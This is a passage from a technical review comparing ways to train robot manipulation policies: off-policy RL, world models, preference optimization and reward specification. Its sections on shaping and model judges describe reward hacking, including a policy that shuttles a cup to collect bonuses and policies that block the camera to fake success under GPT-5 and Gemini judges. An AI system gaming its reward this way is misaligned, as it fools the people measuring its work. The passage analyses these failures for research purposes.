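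Researchers who train real robots therefore mostly reuse old attempts, collect new ones in large batches, or train the policy in a world model.

### Learning from a hundred stored attempts

Q-VGM depends on a critic, a network that predicts how much reward will follow from a proposed action chunk in the robot's current situation. The critic learns from every stored attempt, including failures. The policy can then learn to produce chunks that the critic scores higher, without running each one on the robot.

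Using a critic to improve a flow-matching policy is difficult because the direct approach backpropagates the critic's gradient through every denoising step. When Wang and colleagues tried this without an imitation term to stabilize training, the gradients became unstable and average success on LIBERO fell to 36.1%.

Their own method works only on the last few steps, when the motion is nearly complete:

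1. The software estimates the finished action chunk from the partly formed one.
2. It moves that chunk up to three small steps in the direction that raises the critic's score, and stops early if the score no longer rises.
3. It trains the policy to head towards the adjusted chunk from the same partly formed motion.

Each correction passes through only one network prediction. The small steps also keep the new chunk close to actions the robot has tried, where the critic is most reliable.

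Q-VGM raised average success from 84.6% to 90.7% using 150 stored attempts per suite, which would take just under 4 hours to collect at 90 seconds each. Imitating the successful attempts in the same data gave only 85.1%. After further training with new attempts, Q-VGM reached 98.4%, one percentage point above PPO.

Wang and colleagues then tried the stored-data version on a real two-armed robot that had to hand over a microphone, pick up a cup and lift a pot. For each task they collected 10 demonstrations and 100 attempts, which would take about 2.5 hours. In 20 trials per task, successes rose from 12 to 19 for the microphone, 15 to 20 for the cup and 13 to 20 for the pot. Imitating the successful attempts instead gave 15, 17 and 15.

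These gains are large for so little robot time, but the test was small, and the objects started in positions similar to those in training. Wang and colleagues did not run PPO on the real robot, so they showed the fivefold saving only in simulation.

### How π*0.6 learns from good and bad experience

Amin and colleagues reuse attempts differently, with a method they call RECAP. It trains the policy by imitation but labels each stored action as better or worse than expected, so the policy learns the difference.

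The labels come from a value function, a smaller vision-language model that looks at the camera images and predicts how the attempt will go. The robot receives a reward of −1 for every step until it finishes, and a large penalty if it fails. For an attempt that is going well, the value V is therefore roughly minus the number of steps left. The software compares this prediction with another one 50 steps later, which is about a second of movement:

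Â_t = (sum of rewards over the next 50 steps) + V(s_{t+50}) − V(s_t)

Suppose the value function predicts that the robot needs 1,000 more steps to shelve the cup. The robot grasps the handle cleanly, and 50 steps later the value function predicts 900 more. The advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = +50, because the robot is 50 steps ahead of the original prediction. If the robot had fumbled the handle and the prediction had risen to 1,050, the advantage would have been −50 − 1,050 + 1,000 = −100.

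The software then adds the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the policy's input. Amin and colleagues generally set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from new attempts counted as positive. For T-shirts they used 10%, because the demonstrations had already produced a reliable but slow policy and they wanted to select only its fastest attempts. Corrections by a human operator always count as positive. The policy trains on all the data, with the label left out 30% of the time. When the robot is deployed, the software supplies the positive label to prompt the policy for the kind of action that went better than expected.

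The advantages of this method over PPO on a real robot are that it doesn't need action probabilities and can use attempts from any earlier policy or from people. After each batch, Amin and colleagues add the new attempts to the old ones and retrain from the original pretrained model. Restarting from that model prevents small errors from building up over several rounds.

The RECAP experiments also included PPO and advantage-weighted regression (AWR), trained on the same T-shirt data. AWR imitates stored actions too, but gives more weight to those with a higher advantage and largely ignores the rest. It reached a reasonable success rate but produced slow movements. PPO was stable only with a very tight limit on how far the policy could change, and then improved little. RECAP completed far more shirts per hour than either. PPO is designed to learn from fresh attempts, so these results show how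 it fared under the restrictions of a real robot but are little evidence of how it performs in its normal setting.

The amount of data varied by task:

- **T-shirts and shorts.** Four robots collected 300 attempts in each of two rounds, without human corrections. Success passed 90% after the first round, and the number of items folded per hour had risen by 50% after the second. The 600 attempts amount to 15 hours at 90 seconds each, or 33 hours if every attempt lasted the full 200 seconds.
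- **Cardboard boxes.** Each of two rounds consisted of 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with human corrections. Output per hour fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. The 1,920 attempts amount to 48 hours at 90 seconds each, or 320 hours at the full 600 seconds.
- **A T-shirt with its collar facing up.** This was a test of whether training could remove one particular fault. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

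On espresso making and a more varied laundry task, training on the robot's own experience more than doubled output per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. If 320 hours of training double a robot's output, the robot makes up the lost time after another 320 hours of work, or sooner if some of the boxes it made during training are usable.

These figures cover only the final stage of training. The pretrained model had already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, and people still had to judge the attempts, correct the robot and reset the scenes.

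### Practising in a world model

A world model lets a policy train on-policy without moving the robot. In WoVR, the policy outputs an action chunk, a video model with about 5 billion parameters predicts what the cameras would see, and the policy responds to the predicted images. A small network estimates whether the task has succeeded. GRPO can then train the policy on as many of these attempts as the available compute allows.

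Jiang and colleagues gave WoVR the same 2,500 attempts per suite as GRPO. WoVR used them to train the world model and raised the weak policy from 40.5% to 69.5% and the strong one from 88.1% to 96.0%. WMPO, an earlier method of the same type, raised the weak policy to 50.9%.

The world model may predict a success that could not happen. For example, the predicted video might show the cup rising even though the gripper closed beside the handle, and reinforcement learning would then reward the bad grip. Errors also accumulate because each prediction builds on earlier ones. To limit them, WoVR always keeps the first real image as a reference and starts some imagined attempts close to the point where the policy usually fails, which leaves less time for errors to grow.

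It also updates the world model once the policy has improved. Of the 2,500 attempts, 1,500 came from the original policy and 1,000 from a partly trained one. Jiang and colleagues tested the value of this split on two LIBERO suites:

| Attempts used to train the world model | Average success |
|---|---|
| 1,500 from the original policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 from the original policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 from the original policy and 1,000 from the improved one | 82.5% |

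Collecting an extra 1,000 attempts added 1.7 points with the old policy and 6.7 points with the new one. When robot time is limited, it can help to save some of it until the policy has changed.

The method replaces robot time with computing time. The world model generates 23 frames per second, so an imagined attempt of 512 frames takes about 22 seconds and needs no reset. On real robots, average success over three tasks rose from 51.1% to 80.0% on a Franka arm and from 15.5% to 28.9% on a less precise AgileX Piper arm, with 30 trials per task.

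### Training a small specialist

Some researchers save robot time by training a separate, smaller policy for one job. HIL-SERL, from 2024, was an influential early system. In *FIERCE*, Tan, Tu and colleagues (2026) describe it as combining demonstrations, human corrections and sample-efficient reinforcement learning. Their own method uses a generalist or a set of demonstrations to get the small policy started, then improves it through its own attempts.

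With so few attempts, knowing only whether each one succeeded gives little information about which movements to change. Tan and colleagues therefore train an evaluator to estimate both progress and the risk of failure. These estimates can conflict. For example, pushing a misaligned plug towards its socket may look like progress while making a jam more likely, and pulling back to realign it may look like a setback. The shaped reward combines the verified result and a bonus for progress with penalties for time taken and predicted failure. An off-policy method then learns from both old and new attempts.

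On a real Franka arm, the small policy made 300 attempts at each of two tasks, equivalent to 7.5 hours per task. Success rose from 30% to 91% at putting a peg in a hole, and from 38% to 93% at stacking cups. Without the failure penalty, it reached 82% and 88%. The penalty also saved robot time. With it, the policy passed 80% success after about 180 attempts at the peg task and 150 at cup stacking, compared with about 270 and 210 without it.

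Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the difference may be luck. Tan and colleagues also warn that the 300 attempts are only part of what the method requires. The count excludes the initial demonstrations, the evaluator's adaptation, resets, human interventions and testing. The team tested the policy after every 30 attempts. If each of the ten tests took 20 trials, testing alone would have added 200 attempts, or 5 hours.

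The small policy also responds faster, in about 22 milliseconds compared with 94 for π0.5. But it does only one job, so a robot with ten jobs would need ten rounds of training.

### Spreading the cost over many tasks

Training a generalist on many tasks at once might reduce the robot time needed for each new one. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) by training π0.5 on 1 to 144 tasks, such as picking up a box or a spoon in a particular kitchen. The whole experiment ran in simulation, so it used no robot time.

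The policy started with a success rate of about 30%. It made 20 attempts at each task, trained on the results, and repeated this for 10 rounds, or up to 15 for the largest set of tasks. At 90 seconds each, the 43,200 attempts in the longest runs would take a real robot 1,080 hours. Each task would take 7.5 hours, as long as the main training phase of FIERCE.

Korniak and colleagues compared three ways of using the attempts. The first imitated the successful ones. The second left the policy unchanged, but had it propose 32 action chunks at a time and used a critic to choose the best. The third, OGPO, trained the policy itself to produce chunks that the critic scored highly. When the policy trained on several tasks, OGPO scored 43 to 50 points higher than imitation on those tasks, and the critic-selection method scored 15 to 21 points higher than imitation.

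The most important result for robot time is that training on many tasks can improve a policy on tasks outside the training set. After this training, the methods with a critic beat the original policy by up to 58 points in new scenes and up to 39 points with new objects, so a developer could add some new jobs without collecting any attempts for them. Training on one task made the policy worse with unfamiliar objects.

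Skills transferred best between objects that need a similar grip. Practice with spatulas appeared to help with forks and knives, but OGPO became worse than the original policy at picking up wine bottles. On LIBERO, where the tasks differ more from each other, neither imitation nor selection by the critic improved success on unseen tasks. These results give no reason to expect that 1,080 hours of practice picking things up would teach a robot to fold towels.

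In one LIBERO test from the study, the second method performed better when the same number of attempts and training steps was split across more rounds than when all the data was collected first, although the benefit of adding rounds eventually levelled off.

### What preference optimization needs

DPO can train entirely on stored data, but a robot first has to produce the attempts in that data. Zhang and colleagues collected new rollouts before each round of TPO, much as a batched reinforcement learning method does. Three rounds of 128 attempts would take 9.6 hours whether the software converted the results into preference pairs or into advantages.

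The number of pairs can make a dataset look larger than it is. The 15 pairs in the earlier tea example came from only eight attempts, and pairing those attempts added no new data on how the cup slips or the tea sloshes.

Pairs may even need more robot time per attempt, because both attempts should start from the same state. The person resetting the scene has to put the cup in the same place with the same amount of tea. If this adds 30 seconds to each reset, 1,280 attempts take 43 hours instead of 32. GRPO's groups also need matching starting states, while PPO and other methods with a critic can accept varied starting positions more easily.

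Human time depends on where the preferences come from. If the software only pairs successes with failures, nobody has to watch the videos. But people do have to watch them to judge how carefully the robot carried the tea. If the robot moves for 60 of the 90 seconds in each attempt, watching 128 attempts once at normal speed takes about 2 hours, and watching 1,280 takes about 21. Short clips like those Christiano and colleagues used would reduce this work, but they might omit the spill that makes one attempt worse. A success label takes less effort because the person resetting the scene can see whether the cup is on the shelf.

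Preference optimization on stored data should still need less robot time than PPO or GRPO, because it can train repeatedly on the same attempts. It doesn't have this advantage over off-policy reinforcement learning, which can also reuse data. Q-VGM improved performance on three real tasks using only 100 stored attempts for each, and RECAP keeps all its earlier data. If a company already has recordings of its robots at work, either approach can use them without additional robot time. World models don't favour either approach, since Jiang and colleagues cite methods that use predicted outcomes to construct preferences.

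Comparisons could also save robot time by getting more information from each attempt once the robot almost always succeeds. That information would come from a person judging which delivery was neater, and the person would need time to watch the attempts.

### Robot, human and computing hours

The table below lists the three kinds of resource use separately. Robot hours are based on an assumed 90 seconds per attempt. For simulations, the figure in brackets is the time the same attempts would take on a real robot. Blank cells mean no figure is available. The last row is the worked example above, not an experiment.

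| Training | Attempts | Robot hours | Human hours | Computing hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks | 21,269 | 0 (532) | | |
| Q-VGM, ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks | 3,969 | 0 (99) | | |
| Q-VGM, one real task | 100 | 2.5 | | |
| WoVR, ten LIBERO tasks | 2,500 | 0 (62.5) | | |
| RECAP, T-shirts and shorts | 600 | 15 | | |
| RECAP, boxes | 1,920 | 48 | | |
| FIERCE, one real task | 300 | 7.5 | | |
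| OGPO, one simulated task | 200 | 0 (5) | | 2–5 |
| OGPO, 144 simulated tasks | 43,200 | 0 (1,080) | | about 200 |
| One round of human comparisons | 128 | 3.2 | 2.1 for viewing | |

The computing hours are elapsed time on machines with four GPUs each, so 200 hours on one machine would be 800 GPU-hours.

Counting human hours could change how the methods rank. If one person stays beside one robot, 532 robot-hours also take 532 hours of human work, or more than 13 forty-hour weeks. One person looking after four robots would need 133 hours. A method that needs more attempts could therefore be cheaper overall if its robots seldom need help and can reset their own scenes.

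## Do comparisons remove the work of specifying a reward?

Human comparisons remove part of the work. A person can prefer one delivery of a cup of tea to another without a spill sensor or a formula for carefulness. But a developer still has to choose which rollouts to compare, tell the annotators what to look for and decide what to do when they disagree. A vision-language model can also compare two videos, using written criteria instead of a formula. GRAPE, the method that introduced TPO, instead ranks rollouts by a score, so someone still has to specify a reward.

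### Building a success detector

A success reward needs a rule that software can check while the robot is training. For the cup, an engineer has to decide whether "on the shelf" includes a cup lying on its side, whether the gripper must have let go, and how long the cup must stay put. Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies*, trained π0.5 on four fast-moving tasks and wrote a separate detector for each:

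| Task | The detector reports success when | Extra measurements used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Picking a block off a rotating plate | the hand's height reading is above 0.30 and the gripper is closed past a midway threshold, for 5 steps in a row | None |
| Taking an object from another robot arm | the gripper is closed and the wrist camera still detects the object, for 5 steps in a row | None |
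| Balancing a ping-pong ball on a plate | the ball stays within a set distance of the centre for 10 frames in a row | Plate centre, ball position and ball velocity |
| Kicking a ball past a moving defender | a similar camera-based rule is satisfied | The defender's position and velocity |

The robot takes 30 steps a second, so the ball has to stay near the centre for only a third of a second. Requiring several steps in a row makes one misread image less likely to count as a success.

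The rule for picking, as described, doesn't mention the block, so a robot that closed its gripper on nothing and raised its hand would also satisfy it. The trained policy didn't exploit this gap, since a human observer checked the final trials separately and counted 30 successes out of 30. The policy could already pick up the block in 19 of 30 trials before reinforcement learning, which probably helped. A policy starting from random movements might have learned to raise an empty gripper first.

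The critic and a small network that corrects the VLA's actions received the extra measurements, but the VLA did not. For the ball-balancing task, Dong and colleagues removed the height of the robot's hand from the critic's input. The hand drifted steadily up or down while the robot balanced the ball, so the critic could have inferred the elapsed time from the height and used it to predict reward.

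With this work and at most 10 minutes of robot data per task, average success rose from 12.5 to 29 out of 30. But each new task needs a new detector, which the team lists as a limitation, and a person still reset some scenes.

A learned classifier can replace the handwritten rule, but it needs labelled examples. *WMPO* (2025) describes one that scores short video clips. The final clip of each successful rollout is a positive example, while earlier clips from successes and any clips from failures are negative examples. The classifier then scores successive clips from a new rollout, which counts as a success if any clip scores above a threshold chosen using validation data.

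The threshold matters with larger models too. *VLAW* (2026) fine-tuned a vision-language model to judge rollouts and found that its plain yes-or-no answers were too often "yes". Counting a rollout as successful only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 greatly reduced false successes. A stricter threshold can also reject real successes, so someone has to decide which error does more harm.

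Handwritten rules can be wrong even in a simulator, where software knows the exact position of every object. *PROVE* (2026) describes an automatic evaluator for robots that move around and handle objects. The evaluator's verdicts disagreed with the simulator's built-in success rules on 8,677 rollouts. Annotators who watched the videos without seeing either verdict agreed with the evaluator in 95.4% of these cases, so by human judgment the rules mislabeled more than 8,000 rollouts. The 95.4% isn't the rules' overall error rate, because it excludes every rollout on which the rules and the evaluator agreed.

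### What shaping adds, and how it goes wrong

Suppose an engineer adds a bonus of 0.1 whenever the cup moves 10 centimetres closer to the shelf, with no penalty for moving it away. The robot can carry the cup back and forth and collect the bonus repeatedly. If delivering the cup earns a reward of 1, ten of these trips earn just as much. This is reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward without doing what the designer wanted.

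Potential-based shaping prevents this particular trick. The engineer defines a potential φ, which measures how promising a situation is, and rewards changes in it:

r′_t = r_t + γ φ(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_t)

Let φ be 0 when the cup is on the counter and 1 when it is on the shelf. With γ = 1, carrying the cup from φ = 0.5 to φ = 0.6 adds 0.1 to the reward, and carrying it back subtracts 0.1, so a round trip adds nothing. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) combines this shaping term with a success reward on real robots, because any policy optimal for the shaped reward is also optimal for the success reward alone.

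*Robo-Dopamine* (2025) gives the reason. When the added terms are summed over a rollout, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and they cancel. After T steps, what remains is

γ^T φ(s_T) − φ(s_0)

If the rollout continues indefinitely and γ is below 1, the first term vanishes. The second depends only on the starting state, which the policy can't change. But real attempts have a time limit, so unless the engineer sets the potential to zero at the end, the robot still earns some reward for holding the cup near the shelf when time runs out.

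The guarantee also limits what this form of shaping can teach. If the original reward ranks a clean delivery and a sloppy one equally, the shaped reward does too. To make the robot prefer the clean one, the engineer has to add a term that changes the goal, such as a penalty for spilling, and choose its weight without the guarantee.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, describe handwritten shaping terms as laborious to design and brittle when objects or surroundings change. They instead learn a reward from videos of experts. This reward equalled or beat handwritten ones on several difficult simulated tasks, but they still added a check for unfamiliar situations and a separate module for grasping, partly to prevent reward hacking.

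### A video-language model as the only reward

A more ambitious approach is to describe the task in a sentence and let a model judge the video. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter model to do this. At each step, the model receives the task description, the first image, some recent images and its previous estimate of progress. It writes a short explanation of what has changed and outputs a progress score between −100 and 100. The software clips and rescales this score, then uses it directly as the reward.

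The user no longer writes a reward for each task, but the developers had to define progress when they built the training data. In simulated videos, they calculated it from the gripper's distance to the object and the object's distance to the goal, with a weight tuned to the task. In real videos, they assumed that a later moment in an expert's demonstration showed more progress. They also needed examples of failure, so they inserted random actions into simulated demonstrations and played parts of the real videos backwards. They produced about 1.2 million written explanations from 41,000 videos and added general data on spatial and temporal reasoning.

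They then trained small policies on 40 tasks, starting from random movements and using the model's score as the only reward. The policies reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks, compared with 7 when GPT-5 was the judge and 5 with the best Gemini model they tried. Six of the 40 tasks used a real robot arm. Each of these had a single training run of up to two hours, and a person reset the scene by hand.

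People still had to define success to measure these results. On the real robot, a drawer counted as closed when it passed a piece of tape about a centimetre from the end. The policy learned without access to that rule, but people needed it to distinguish actual success from a high score.

Schroeder and colleagues made that comparison. With GPT-5 and Gemini as judges, many policies earned high progress scores while failing at the task. These policies had found positions that looked like success, for instance by blocking the camera's view so that an object seemed to have been lifted. With SOLE-R1 as the judge, failed policies more often had low scores. Those scores correctly indicated failure but were too flat or noisy to help the policies improve.

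The researchers reviewed 100 rollouts by hand and sorted the judges' errors by main cause:

| Main cause of error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% |
| Could not tell the object's state from the view | 29% | 11% |
| Gave credit because the scene looked close to the goal | 15% | 18% |
| Reported a success that had not happened | 9% | 42% |
| Other | 13% | 15% |

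The examples of failure seem to have been important, because reward hacking became more common when the developers trained a version on only expert demonstrations and reversed videos, without the random mistakes. A judge trained on few failed grasps may reward a gripper just for being close to the cup's handle.

There is much less evidence for adapting generalist policies. In one test with a pretrained VLA and an ambiguous instruction in a cluttered scene, SOLE-R1's rewards raised success from 2% to a median of 12%, while a success reward produced no improvement. Schroeder and colleagues warn that policies can still exploit errors in unfamiliar situations, so a physical robot needs separate safety measures.

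The task description also needs careful wording because rephrasing it can change the reward. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested whether judges give the same rollout the same reward when the task description is reworded. When the wording switched between describing an action and describing a goal, some general-purpose models gave the same rollout both a failing and a passing score in more than half of the benchmark. For example, "put the cup on the shelf" and "the cup is on the shelf" could produce different rewards. Models whose scores contradicted each other more often also chose worse rollouts from a set of candidates, even when their average errors were similar.

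### How GRAPE produces its comparisons

GRAPE trains OpenVLA on preference pairs, but no person ranks the rollouts. Zhang and colleagues wanted to avoid the cost of human annotation, so they built a scoring system:

1. A vision-language model divides the task into stages. To put a grape in a bowl, for example, the robot grasps the grape, moves it to the bowl and drops it.
2. Vision software locates key points in the images, such as the centres of the grape and the bowl.
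3. GPT-4o writes a short program for each stage that calculates a cost from the positions of the gripper and the key points.
4. The software combines these costs with a success check and the policy's own probability of producing the rollout.
5. It ranks the rollouts by this score and pairs the best with the worst.

People wrote the prompt for the third step, which includes a worked example about putting a carrot on a plate and instructions such as making grasping a separate stage and avoiding path costs for towels. The user also chooses whether the costs should measure task completion, safety or efficiency.

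The score for a rollout y is

score(y) = 0.01 × log π(y | x) + 0.01 × E(y) + 2 × S(y)

S(y) is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. E(y) multiplies e^(−cost) across all stages. Zhang and colleagues chose this product to reflect how early mistakes affect later stages, but it equals e^(−total cost). Used alone, E(y) would therefore rank rollouts exactly as the sum of their costs would, and a mistake in the first stage would count no more than one with the same cost in the last.

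None of the published example costs can be negative, so E(y) lies between 0 and 1 and can add at most 0.01 to the score, compared with 2 for success. Yet Zhang and colleagues say they chose the weights to make the three terms contribute comparably. Their software may scale the costs differently from the published formula.

The likelihood term favours behaviour to which the policy already assigns high probability. It also favours short rollouts, because it adds up a log-probability for every action. If the average log-probability per action is −2, a 100-step rollout loses 2 points and a 200-step rollout loses 4. A 200-step success would then only tie with a 100-step failure, apart from the tiny contribution of the costs.

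The example programs show how a written cost can fail to measure what it is meant to. The last stage's program is supposed to ensure that the grape rests in the bowl, but it measures the distance from the gripper to the bowl. A robot that dropped the grape on the way and then moved its empty gripper over the bowl would have a low cost. The safety program adds a cost when the gripper comes too close to an obstacle. If it were used for the tea, a robot could swing the cup hard enough to spill it and incur no added cost, as long as the gripper stayed away from obstacles.

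GRAPE's comparisons therefore come from a written reward. A reinforcement learning algorithm could have used that reward's scores directly. Turning the scores into pairs discards how far apart the two scores in each pair were.

### What each part of the score contributed

Zhang and colleagues tested the score in Simpler-Env, a simulator designed to resemble real robot setups. The averages below cover familiar tasks and tasks with new objects, new sizes and shapes, or reworded instructions.

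| How they chose the training pairs | Average success |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 29.5% |
| Score without the success term | 34.4% |
| A random success and a random failure | 34.6% |
| Score without the stage costs | 36.8% |
| Score without the policy's likelihood | 38.6% |
| Full score | 43.1% |

The full score beat random success-failure pairs by 8.5 points, so the extra specification helped. But without the success term, the costs and the likelihood together did no better than the random pairs, so the language model's cost functions didn't replace the success detector.

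Part of the advantage may come from tasks on which every attempt failed, which the full score can use but random success-failure pairing can't. The team collected five rollouts per task. If each had a 29.5% chance of success, all five would fail on about one task in six. The team also didn't report how much the results vary between training runs, so the smaller differences in the table may be chance.

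More rounds of new rollouts and preference training helped little. Average success was 43.1% after the first round, 44.8% after the second and 44.9% after the third.

### Changing the objective

To train for safety or efficiency, Zhang and colleagues lowered the threshold for collision costs or path costs and ranked the rollouts again. They measured how often the robot collided with something, how many steps it took and how often it succeeded:

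| Training | Real collisions | Real steps | Real success | Simulated collisions | Simulated steps | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 53.3% | 142 | 34.6% | 66.5% | 73 | 27.5% |
| GRAPE for task completion | 38.6% | 132 | 58.5% | 59.5% | 70 | 42.5% |
| GRAPE for safety | 29.8% | 146 | 54.3% | 46.0% | 74 | 37.0% |
| GRAPE for efficiency | 58.5% | 126 | 51.7% | 57.5% | 65 | 38.5% |

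On real robots, the safety version reduced the collision rate from 53.3% to 29.8%. Training for task completion alone achieved most of that drop, lowering the rate to 38.6%, probably because a more competent robot bumps into fewer things. The safety objective accounted for the remaining 8.8 points, but the success rate was 4.2 points lower than with the task-completion version. In simulation, the safety objective mattered more, accounting for 13.5 points of the 20.5-point drop.

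The efficiency version was the fastest, but on real robots it collided slightly more often than the policy trained only to imitate demonstrations. Its cost functions favored short paths, which may run close to obstacles. Ranking pairs for speed can make a policy less safe, just as a badly weighted reward can.

These results show that preference optimization can teach a policy more than task success when the ranking contains the relevant information. That information came from formulas here, so the results don't show that it has to come from comparisons.

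### Whole rollouts compared with single steps

Zhang and colleagues also compared GRAPE with a version of DPO that learned from preferences at each step. On a real robot arm, each model made ten attempts at each of 30 tasks. Average success was 32.3% after SFT, 39.3% with step-wise DPO and 50.3% with GRAPE. In Simpler-Env, step-wise DPO reached 33.7% and GRAPE reached 43.1%. For the real-world preference data, they collected only 75 rollouts and kept 30, the best and the worst for each of 15 tasks.

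They think this is because labels for individual steps are noisy, while a label for the whole rollout reflects its outcome. An action that looks worse at the time, such as setting the cup down to improve the grip, may make the delivery succeed. But the choice between the two depends largely on how someone labels the steps. Wu and colleagues constructed comparisons between action chunks at the same state, and they had good reasons to prefer these shorter units. Either way, a person or a program must specify what makes one step better than another.

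### When people make the comparisons

Human comparisons save work when tasks vary too much for one scoring rule. In *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators at different sites compared seven generalist policies on real robots, without a fixed list of tasks or environments. Their more than 600 paired evaluations produced a more accurate ranking than conventional centralized tests did. *RoboArena* evaluates policies rather than training them, but it shows that people's judgments can be combined across tasks that have no common measure of quality.

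With comparisons, the work of specifying a reward shifts first to choosing what to show, because pairs that contrast a delivered cup with a dropped one can't teach neatness. *R2S-Eval* (Wang, Ruan et al., 2026) selected 200 pairs of videos for vision-language models to compare, roughly balanced across policies and outcomes. Both videos in a pair showed the same task from the same starting arrangement. The paper highlights one pair in which both attempts succeed, one smoothly and the other after a failed first grasp.

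The annotators also need to know what "better" means. In that study, three people and the automated judge used the same written criteria, which covered smoothness, continuity, progress and visible signs of contact and effort. The people had to choose one video even when the two were close. The criteria are less exact than a formula and much easier to write, but they still determine what the robot would learn from the answers.

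Without clear criteria, people may be unable to compare rollouts consistently. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a robot had to move toast onto a plate with a spatula. In one rollout the robot might use its gripper fingers, which is unhygienic, and in another it might use the spatula but drop the toast. One annotator could care more about hygiene and another about whether the toast reached the plate.

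Torne and colleagues therefore let annotators name their own criteria and choose a winner for each. For the toast task, annotators made 1,477 comparisons across 295 pairs of rollouts, or about five per pair, under 41 different labels. Each comparison took roughly half as long as a single overall preference, since an annotator could judge several criteria after watching the videos once. At that rate, making five comparisons for a pair takes about two and a half times as long as giving one overall preference.

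The annotator's criteria changed as the robot improved. While the robot was learning to fold shorts, the annotator first noted whether each fold happened. Once the folds were reliable, the annotator also looked at wrinkles and alignment. An engineer writing a reward at the start might have left wrinkles out, or included them long before the robot could do anything about them.

The researchers used these answers to train a reward model and then a policy. In a simulated rearrangement task, the policy succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 79% when trained with the same number of overall preferences and 17% for a method that learned from success and speed. The difference between the two kinds of preference is within the reported uncertainty. Averaged over four real tasks, the new method scored 38 percentage points higher than the next best. Some specification remained, because a person or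 program had to merge similar labels into a list for the policy and choose a target score for each criterion when running the robot.

Annotators also disagree about rollouts, though relatively little about whether a rollout succeeded. In the PROVE study, which used a fixed rule for completion, a second annotator gave the same success label as the first on 95.4% of 1,000 rollouts. Annotators have more room for legitimate disagreement when choosing between two successful deliveries, especially if one is faster and the other is smoother.

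Wang, Ruan and colleagues settled disagreements by majority vote. That is reasonable for an evaluation, but DPO then treats a 2–1 split as a certain win, so the loss no longer limits the gap between the two rollouts. Keeping all three votes would preserve the limit. A developer who prefers to follow one particular user has to give that person's votes more weight, which is also a decision about the goal.

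### Who specifies what

The table covers the main decisions under each kind of feedback. A developer may also combine several of them, as Zhang and colleagues did.

| Feedback | What the developer specifies | What a model or annotator decides | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success detector | Measurements, thresholds and how long the result must last | Nothing with a written rule; whether the task succeeded with a learned classifier | The wrong outcome also satisfies the rule |
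| Shaped reward | The success check, the extra terms and their weights | Nothing, if the terms are written by hand | The robot collects a bonus without finishing the task |
| Model judge | The task description, the camera views and the judge's training data | How much progress the robot has made | The judge misses a contact or reports a false success |
| Synthetic pairs, as in GRAPE | The prompt, the objective, the thresholds, the weights and the success check | The stages and the cost formulas | The formulas leave out something important |
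| Human pairs | Which rollouts to show, the criteria or who may choose them, and how to settle disagreements | Which rollout is better | Annotators apply different criteria |

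## Which raises success more, preference optimization or on-policy reinforcement learning?

On-policy reinforcement learning raises success more when the policy can practise thousands of times, which usually takes a simulator or a world model. When both approaches get the same few hundred or thousand rollouts and no other practice, DPO has done slightly better than GRPO. That is why studies disagree about which is better. All of them took their preference pairs from software, mostly from some measure of task success, so they can't show whether training on human preferences works better than training on rewards.

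### Practice in a simulator

PPO outperformed GRPO and DPO when Liu and colleagues used each to train OpenVLA on the same simulated task in ManiSkill. A robot arm had to put one of 16 objects on a plate, and the table's appearance (one of 16) and the starting positions varied. The researchers first trained OpenVLA on 140 demonstrations, then ran each algorithm with two random seeds. Every algorithm learned from the same reward, which was 0.1 for grasping the right object and holding on to it, and 1.0 for placing it.

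The paper plots the results as curves and gives no final success rates for GRPO and DPO, but it describes both as struggling to learn. In a later test with three seeds, PPO succeeded in 93.8% of attempts under the training conditions, compared with 78.1% for a policy that had imitated 16,000 demonstrations.

PPO beat every version of GRPO that the team tried, whether or not the rollouts in a group began from the same state.

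The comparison with DPO was less even. PPO could collect new rollouts until it stopped improving, which took about 42 hours on one GPU in the main experiments. DPO had a fixed set of stored rollouts, and the researchers don't report its size. To keep the feedback equal, they also dropped the stage costs and the likelihood term from the score that Zhang and colleagues had designed for TPO. Two attempts that both missed the object therefore got the same score, however close the gripper came. This sparse reward hinders PPO less because PPO has a value function.

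PPO also had far more practice than most real robots could manage. It needed about 400,000 simulated steps to overtake the 16,000-demonstration policy on unseen objects and tables. At 80 steps and 90 seconds per attempt, that would be 5,000 attempts over 125 hours. Through this practice, the policy learned to recover from surprises. When the software moved the object partway through an attempt, PPO succeeded 74.5% of the time, compared with 28.6% for imitation. The test did not include DPO.

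A newer model shows the same order for the two on-policy algorithms. *D-VLA* (2026) describes a system for running many simulations in parallel, and it includes a comparison of PPO and GRPO on π0.5. The task was again to put objects on a plate in ManiSkill, with 384 simulated environments and 300 training iterations in three different software frameworks:

| Training software | GRPO success | PPO success |
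|---|---|---|
| RLinf-co | 58.8% | 73.7% |
| RL-VLA³ | 63.8% | 80.0% |
| D-VLA | 78.7% | 86.3% |

PPO's success rate was 8 to 16 percentage points higher than GRPO's, although GRPO ran 31% to 67% faster. The choice of software framework mattered about as much as the choice of algorithm, since GRPO in the best framework scored higher than PPO in the worst. A ten-point gap between two studies may therefore reflect the quality of their software. The success rates were measured during the last 50 training steps, not in separate tests, and the experiment didn't include DPO.

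### The same number of rollouts for everyone

DPO did better when it and GRPO had to share a small budget. *WMPO* describes an experiment with OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that here produced eight actions at a time. The team trained it on 300 demonstrations for each of four simulated MimicGen tasks, then allowed each method 128 or 1,280 rollouts. One of the methods was GRPO inside a world model, which the team fitted to the same rollouts. The team tested every policy from 128 starting states per task:

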